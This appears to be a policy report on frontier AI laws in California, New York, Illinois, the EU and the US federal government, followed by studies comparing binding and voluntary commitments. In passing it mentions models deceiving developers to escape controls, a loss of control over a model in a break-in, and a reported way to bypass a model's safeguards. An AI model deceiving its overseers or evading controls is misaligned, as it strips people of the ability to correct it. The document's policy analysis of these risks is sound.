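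The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers need a framework, which must explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

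Every covered developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved in them. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), they can include all this in the model card they already publish.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also accepts reports from the public. *SB 53* exempts the reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework much more easily than whether it has reported an incident. The law partly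 offsets this secrecy by protecting employees who report catastrophic risks and requiring large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act reached its final form on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert, says the amendments brought the act closer to California's law, but New York allows only 72 hours to report incidents. Another firm, Davis Polk, says large developers must "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write further rules.

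Starting in 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York does, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
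| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 1 January 2028 |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general and the new office | Attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed its own standards. A developer with a demanding framework could therefore fail despite doing more for safety than one that could easily pass with a lax framework. All three laws share this weakness because they require disclosure and consistency but let the company decide how much risk is acceptable.

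Legislators had tried to go further. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also set fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The final law has no such ban and much lower fines. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill with a similar ban, and he signed SB 53 a year later.

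### The fine and the revenue

For a company that barely counts as large, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, or about 17 hours of revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal. At that rate, it takes in $1 million in less than 11 minutes.

Suppose a company would delay a model by a week and lose $20 million in profit if it followed its framework. If ignoring the framework carries a 50 percent chance of a single $1 million fine, the expected penalty is $500,000. The expected fines would match the gain only if there were 40 separate violations, each with the same chance of a fine. These figures are invented, but the real gain from an earlier launch could easily be larger.

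Most of the deterrent must therefore come from elsewhere. A lawsuit by the attorney general could expose internal documents, alarm business customers and help anyone who later sued over an accident. Companies also care about their standing with the officials who write the next law. Most of this harm is to a company's reputation, and breaking a voluntary commitment can cause it too, but a company will find it harder to dismiss a breach of law as a difference of opinion with critics.

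### Europe's code and the duties behind it

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, pose "systemic risk". Their developers must test them, assess and reduce the risks, secure them against theft, and report serious incidents. The legal duty to reduce risks applies whatever a company's own documents say.

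The Act does not spell out how to do this. The European Commission had independent experts draft a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and following the code gives a company an accepted way to show that it meets its duties. A company that refuses to sign has the same duties but must show compliance by other means, so it can expect more questions.

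OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI all signed the code within weeks. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Companies set their own limits on acceptable risk under the code's safety chapter, as they do under the Seoul promises. But the code also requires them to send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, which can object.

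The Commission's enforcement powers over these models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that is $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. A fine in the first few months was unlikely because the Commission must first gather evidence and hear the company's answer. Models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

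### What companies have changed so far

The clearest effect of SB 53 is on the documents that developers publish. In December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Anthropic kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that could go beyond what the law required. Two months later, it revised the voluntary policy to remove its general promise to pause.

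The promise might not have survived in a legally binding framework either. SB 53 lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore stops a developer from quietly ignoring a promise but lets it withdraw one openly. It also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep ambitious promises out of the framework, because the state can enforce what is in it.

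The first prominent allegation of a breach came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as having High capability for cyberattacks. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

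The dispute shows how much depends on wording. OpenAI wrote the sentence, interpreted it and could rewrite it. A court might prefer the plain meaning to OpenAI's later explanation, but until one rules on such a case, vague wording protects the company. The law did make the argument more serious, because the group could accuse OpenAI of breaking a statute as well as a promise.

The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows another gap in the law. SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers may therefore not have to report an intrusion that hurts nobody, even though it is the kind of warning a regulator would most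 want.

### The trade commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission can treat a broken public promise as deception without relying on any AI law. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A company has to answer a subpoena, but receiving one doesn't mean it has broken the law.

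The commission has used this power against Facebook. In 2012 the company accepted a binding order to settle charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The commission later found that Facebook had broken the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue. The commission usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, so the penalty came seven years after the first settlement, enough time for AI companies to release several generations of models.

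This kind of enforcement also favours companies that promise little, because a developer that never said it would pause cannot deceive anyone by continuing. SB 53 reduces this problem slightly by requiring every large developer to publish a framework, but a developer can still write one that commits it to little.

### An order to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI

In June 2026 the American government restricted access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It used a legal order for Anthropic's and a request for OpenAI's.

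| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, already in use | GPT-5.6, not yet released |
| Form | Binding export control directive | Request from two White House offices |
| Legal basis | Export control statute and regulations | None claimed |
| Company's response | Both models offline for everyone within hours | Limited preview for selected partners |
| First relaxation | 26 June, for some users of Mythos 5 | 9 July, public release |

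According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate them from other users at short notice, so it shut the models down for everybody. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) was online shortly after midnight, less than seven hours after the directive arrived.

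Anthropic obeyed the order but disagreed with it. It understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards, but said the only demonstration it had seen found minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" statutory process, but said this order did not meet that description. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told lawmakers that the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risk.

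The bureau used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such a letter takes effect immediately and avoids the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires, according to the legal publication Lawfare. That makes the process fast enough for AI, but it also meant that nobody outside government tested the bureau's reasoning beforehand.

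The letter's legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies two authorities in the letter, a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology and a rule on military intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The letter applied that rule to every foreign national. The bureau had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software over the internet was not an export as long as the customers did not receive the underlying technology.

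Fable's users see its answers but never its weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* therefore calls it a "considerable stretch" to treat access as a release of technology. The government could reply that foreign rivals can copy some of a model's abilities by collecting huge numbers of its answers. But the export rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though engineers can reverse-engineer it with enough work. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive.

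Three days later the Commerce Department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction on Mythos 5, but its letter did not cover Fable 5. The order had worked within hours, before any court had decided whether it was lawful. A company that expects to win in court may still obey at once, because violating export controls can lead to prison and the government decides on its future licences.

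### How voluntary was the request?

The request to OpenAI came from the White House's cyber and science offices. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described it as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI began the limited preview on 26 June, the day after Axios reported the request. The first group had 20 partners, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was approving customers individually, according to Quartz (2026).

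No law required OpenAI to agree. An executive order of 2 June let companies voluntarily show the government powerful models up to 30 days before wider release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that this system gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch. When restrictions ended in July, a White House official denied that OpenAI had received clearance, saying "No such permission is required or granted," as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

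Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary too. But OpenAI had just seen the government force its main competitor's models offline, so it had good reason to think a refusal could lead to an order. It had begun discussing the release with officials before the Anthropic directive, which suggests it would have cooperated to some extent anyway. The public launch was delayed by only 13 days. OpenAI said in its announcement that this sort of process should not become "the long-term default".

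The administration still relies on requests. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers until it had made sure the American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report. This request would have delayed an outside safety check. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government had finished its voluntary testing framework in August but not published it, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described uncertainty over the programme that gives trusted partners early access.

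In October the administration's AI task force warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Companies may well obey such a warning, but an unwritten rule gives them little guidance on how to build a safe model, and officials can apply it more strictly to a company they dislike. State laws are much weaker, but they treat companies alike and let developers see their duties in advance.

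### The case against legislating early

One objection is that a law's standards will become outdated as the technology improves. California's law, for example, sets a threshold of 10^26 operations. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match the abilities of a model at that threshold with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations. A new company could then build an equally dangerous model without being covered by the law. SB 53 requires the state's technology department to recommend new definitions, but the legislature still has to adopt them.

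The objection applies less to the frameworks themselves, which companies can update whenever they like, than to laws that would specify particular tests or safeguards. The European Union requires companies to reduce serious risk, which avoids some of the problem but leaves companies less certain about what they must do.

Opponents also worry about cost and competition. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, warned that restricting access to the best American models would depart from a strategy of winning the AI race through innovation. The shutdown of Fable partly supports his warning, since it cut off every customer over a disputed flaw. But it is poor evidence against the state laws, which cannot cut off access to a model. Their main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue,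 most of which had already written frameworks voluntarily.

The complaint about conflicting state rules has more merit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", and the White House has threatened states that regulate AI with lawsuits and the loss of federal broadband money. But a company can meet both California's 15-day limit and New York's 72-hour limit by reporting within 72 hours. The rules would truly conflict only if one state banned what another required. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the three laws "essentially a national framework". Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so few large developers could avoid them. California will also accept compliance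 with a federal reporting standard at least as strict as its own.

### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has moved slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That month, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged senators to let the government, rather than AI companies, set mandatory safety standards.

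*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Adam Schiff | Lori Trahan |
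| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Approval before release | No general licence, but the Commerce Secretary can block a model | Required | No general licence, but the government can block a model |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Licensing conditions | No |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to export licensing. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would go further in regulating development. It would make developers liable when their models harm others through unintended actions and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit could stop a company from handing its AI research over entirely to AI systems, which the state laws would only require it to assess and describe.

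Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, although emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. A regulator needs time to hire evaluators and write standards, and the 2024 DNA screening framework relied on suppliers' word partly because federal agencies had not finished their standards. But the 18 months before these bills appeared included the Hugging Face break-in, both interventions of June 2026 and several generations of models.

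The politics are also uncertain. An earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by the Republican Jay Obernolte, aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with national ones, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version no longer has that aim, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, when sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach into law, but the president, whose June order ruled out mandatory licensing, would have to sign it.

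## What studies of many agreements and industry programmes find

Individual cases can be chosen to support the claim that pledges fail or the claim that treaties do. This kind of selection is harder in studies that compare many agreements, or many states and companies under one agreement. These studies suggest that a legal duty often changes little by itself, and that the best-studied voluntary programme in industry did not reduce pollution.

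### A review of 224 treaty studies

The broadest comparison was published in 2022 by a team led by Steven Hoffman of York University in Toronto. In an article for Democracy Without Borders, Hoffman writes that the team searched 11 databases and screened 24,096 records to find 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects. The team then combined the results of the 82 better studies and found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved what they were meant to.

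In other fields, such as the environment, human rights and security, treaty enforcement was linked to better results, for example through financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Clauses on complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such link, according to York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022). The researchers seem to have planned the comparison in advance, because the protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* lists enforcement as a subgroup. That makes it less likely that they tried many comparisons and reported the one that showed a link.

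Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, advise policymakers that enforcement could make treaties more effective. The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is a correlation, and governments may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already intend to keep. A broad category like "oversight" may also combine real inspections with reporting forms that nobody checks, like those of the Biological Weapons Convention. The 224 studies also cover only treaties that researchers found interesting and could measure, out of at least 250,000.

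The review shows that a legal duty without enforcement is often not enough. It cannot show whether pledges would have done worse, because all the treaties it covered were legally binding. Hoffman also reports that ratification had much smaller effects than earlier steps and that entry into force had none. This could mean that governments respond more to the negotiations and publicity than to the law, or that they adjust before the law applies, as chemical producers did before the Montreal Protocol.

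### Nuclear weapons and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Security treaties are harder to study because few states try to build the weapons these treaties restrict. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) tested whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. The selection effect is a serious problem here, because states that never wanted a bomb had little reason not to join. Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for it by estimating how inclined each government was to make such commitments, and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

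Other researchers disagree. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reproduces Fuhrmann and Lupu's summary of 13 earlier statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* describes two reasons Fuhrmann and Lupu give for why the treaty might work. One is domestic politics. The other is information, since members accept international inspections, which make cheating riskier and reassure their neighbours. CSIS adds that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. However, North Korea began its programme as a member and left before its first test, and Iraq and Libya ran secret programmes as members.

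South Africa shows why the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to isolate. It built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them, and joined in 1991. Statistical studies count it as a member without nuclear weapons, although it had given them up before it signed. There are only a handful of such countries, so a few decisions about how to classify them can change the result. The treaty probably helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but its separate effect may be impossible to measure well.

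### One monetary commitment, five estimates

Economists and political scientists have much better data on a promise that International Monetary Fund (IMF) members can make under Article VIII of its founding treaty. A state that accepts the article must let its residents obtain foreign currency to pay for imports and other current transactions, and it cannot formally withdraw its acceptance. The IMF does not directly reward states for accepting the article, and there are no sanctions for breaking the promise, so the case comes close to testing the effect of a legal duty by itself.

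Beth Simmons (2000) studied up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26 percent), while non-signatories did so in 1,326 of 1,746 (76 percent). After controlling for measurable differences, such as economic growth and the use of IMF loans, she found that signing lowered the chance of restrictions by up to 27 percentage points.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, found that most of the change came before countries signed. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in roughly the four years before they signed. This was partly IMF policy, as staff usually encouraged a country to sign only once it had removed most of its restrictions. Governments already committed to open markets were also more likely to sign, and no dataset measures that commitment directly.

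To deal with this, von Stein estimated one equation for who signs and separate equations for how signatories and non-signatories behave. If a country signs when its measured characteristics suggest it would not, something unmeasured must have led it to sign. Such countries also tended to behave better than their measured characteristics predicted. After removing the influence of these unmeasured factors, von Stein found that signing lowered the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them. From the second year, the effect was close to zero.

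Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract willing states and still hold them to their promise later. They also found that one variable in von Stein's model marked the years after a country had signed. That variable predicts almost perfectly that the country has signed, so a model of this kind cannot produce reliable estimates while including it. They then ran the model without its correction for unmeasured differences, and the 13-point effect rose only to about 16. Most of the fall from 27 therefore came from other choices, such as how each model allowed for the time since a country's last restrictions.

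Simmons and Hopkins preferred to compare similar countries. They sought matches for 66 signatories among non-signatories with the same recent record of restrictions and a similar likelihood of signing, and found good ones for between 42 and 47. In the year after signing, signatories were 24 percentage points less likely than their matches to restrict payments, with a margin of error from 4 to 43 points. Matching cannot correct for unmeasured differences between countries.

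Braumoeller, Marra and colleagues (2018) re-examined the question in *Flexible Causal Inference for Political Science*, using a model that makes weaker assumptions about unmeasured differences.

| Analysis | Correction for selection | Fall in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Raw figures | None | 50 points |
| Simmons | Measured differences | Up to 27 points |
| von Stein | Measured and unmeasured differences | 13 points in the first year, then about zero |
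| Simmons and Hopkins | Matched countries | 24 points in the year after signing |
| Braumoeller and colleagues | Measured and unmeasured differences, with a more flexible model | 6 points on average for signatories |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because some describe a single year and the last is an average over many. But correcting for selection clearly shrinks the raw gap a great deal, and what remains depends heavily on the method. Braumoeller and colleagues think both sides were partly right. Signatories were a self-selected group, as von Stein said, but signing also had a modest effect that lasted about ten years. That seems the most believable reading, though the effect is small for a binding promise.

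The promise matters most when a later government no longer wants to keep it. Another study of Article VIII, by Warren and colleagues, found that a shift to the left or right in the governing party's political orientation affected whether a country complied.

### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the main American trade association created Responsible Care, a code that every member company had to adopt. It listed more than 100 management practices but did not say how much pollution a company should cut. Companies assessed their own progress, nobody checked it, and the association never expelled a member for falling short.

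King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme using data from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. American plants must report their toxic chemical releases, so King and Lenox could weight each release by its toxicity and compare every plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, but that test is weak here because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly in the early years, which would make them look worse. King and Lenox found no sign in any version of their analysis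 that membership helped.

Toxic emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the same period, but the comparison with non-members shows that the programme had little to do with it. Without that comparison, a trade association could have presented the accurate figure as proof of success.

Companies with pollution problems may have joined for protection, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by looking at each company's other plants. If pressure on a plant in New Jersey persuades its owner to join, a sister plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. This method assumes that cleaning up one plant does not make it cheaper to clean up another. Their draft paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, covered 2,735 plants and found that membership did not reduce pollution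 on average. In several versions of the test, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7 to 9 percent relative to similar plants. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), expanded the sample to 3,278 plants.

The association later made outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. These results are discouraging for the AI companies' September accord, which also relies on outside auditors. But a certifier who checks whether a company has the right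 procedures may not notice whether its pollution falls, so a stricter audit could do better.

The best evidence for the programme concerns accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants, and a conference paper by Li and colleagues lists it among the studies that found an improvement among members. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its staff, whereas much of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. Members therefore had more reason to follow the safety code than to cut pollution.

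The programme may also have achieved its other aim of protecting the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that one company's accident did less harm to other chemical companies after the industry set up its self-regulatory body. If so, members gained much of what they wanted without having to cut emissions faster than other companies.

The US government's 33/50 programme had a similar history. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to halve their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995, and total releases halved before the deadline. An early study credited the programme, but Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions*, note that a later study found the effect disappeared after accounting for changes over time common to all companies.

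### European carmakers before and after the law

In 1998 the European carmakers' association promised the European Commission that new cars sold in the EU in 2008 would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre, about 25 percent less than in 1995. The Commission had made clear that it would propose a law if the carmakers missed the target. By early 2007 it was obvious that they would miss it, and in April 2009 the EU adopted binding limits.

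| Year | Average for new cars, g/km | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 186 | None |
| 2008 | 154 | 140, voluntary |
| 2015 | 120 | 130, binding |
| 2019 | 122 | 130, binding |
| 2020 | 108 | 95, binding, with a phase-in until 2021 |

Official emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year under the pledge and nearly 5 grams a year between 2008 and 2015. The pledge covered the industry as a whole, so a company that made heavy, profitable cars could leave the reductions to its rivals. The law gave each manufacturer its own limit and a fine of up to €95 per car for every gram above it. A company that sold a million cars and exceeded its limit by 5 grams could owe as much as €475 million.

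Over the same period, high fuel prices and the recession also pushed buyers towards smaller cars, and several countries began taxing cars by their emissions. Average emissions fell by about 8 grams in 2009 alone, before any limit applied. The drop in 2020 is easier to connect with the law. Emissions had stagnated for several years, then fell by 14 grams in the year the tougher limit began to apply, as the share of electric and plug-in hybrid cars roughly tripled. Generous subsidies for electric cars in Germany and France also helped.

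The official figures also overstate the law's effect. They come from laboratory tests, which manufacturers learned to exploit, for instance by preparing test cars in ways that no driver would. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars on the road emitted about 9 percent more than the official figure in 2001 and 42 percent more in 2015. The official average was about 170 grams in 2001 and fell by 30 percent by 2015. Adjusted by these estimates, average emissions on the road would have fallen by only about 8 percent, from about 185 grams to about 170.

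So the binding limits made carmakers do more than their promise had, but some of that effort went into doing better on the test. A heavy fine gives companies a strong reason to meet whatever the regulator measures. The EU has since introduced a more realistic test and requires new cars to record their actual fuel consumption.

### When non-binding commitments did more

The most serious challenge to the case for binding rules comes from *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (1998), edited by David Victor, Kal Raustiala and Eugene Skolnikoff. The editors concluded from 14 case studies that non-binding commitments were often more ambitious than treaties and sometimes changed behaviour more. Governments complied with most of their treaties, largely because they promised only what they knew they could deliver. They promised more when missing a target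 would not break the law.

In 1988, European and North American governments signed a treaty to stop their emissions of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to acid rain, from rising above the 1987 level after 1994. Twelve European governments also signed a non-binding declaration promising cuts of about 30 percent by 1998. Most of the twelve missed that target, but a country that aimed for 30 percent and achieved 15 would have done more than one that complied with the treaty by keeping its emissions level.

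The selection effect applies here too, since the twelve countries were the ones most willing to act. The book's conclusion also depends on which cases the editors chose, and environmental ministers seldom have the kind of motive to break their own promises that smugglers or people running a weapons programme have to break rules.

Jon Birger Skjærseth, Olav Schram Stokke and Jørgen Wettestad compared the two kinds of commitment more directly in *Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (2006). One of their cases was pollution of the North Sea, where nitrogen and phosphorus feed algae that use up the oxygen in the water. Binding conventions from the 1970s had achieved little. At a 1987 conference in London, ministers promised to cut the amounts of both nutrients reaching vulnerable areas by about half between 1985 and 1995. The promise had no legal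 force, but it was precise, and ministers had to report on it at later conferences.

Most of the countries met the target for phosphorus but fell well short on nitrogen. Phosphorus was fairly easy to cut because much of it came from detergents and sewage, so governments could change products and build treatment plants. Most of the nitrogen came from farmland, and farmers organised to resist limits on fertiliser and manure.

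Skjærseth and colleagues concluded that governments agree on ambitious goals more easily when the goals are non-binding, partly because they can choose who takes part and which sectors to cover. Such goals can also put pressure on reluctant states in later negotiations over binding rules. But the researchers found that governments usually implemented binding rules better, partly because they prepare such rules more thoroughly. Close review of each country's performance also explains part of the difference, and non-binding agreements can include such reviews too.

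Many non-binding agreements do not lead to significant changes in policy. In 2010 the World Health Organization adopted a voluntary code that discourages rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses from countries that are short of them. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports on interviews held in four high-income countries four years later. Most interviewees knew of no significant change in policy or regulation resulting from the code. Interviews can miss less visible effects, but the answers were much the same as in a study 11 months after the code was adopted.

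Nitrogen also shows how slowly a binding rule can work. The EU adopted a directive on nitrates from farming in 1991, and its court found Germany in breach as late as 2018. Germany tightened its fertiliser rules in 2020 under the threat of heavy fines, which no one could have imposed under the ministers' 1987 promise.
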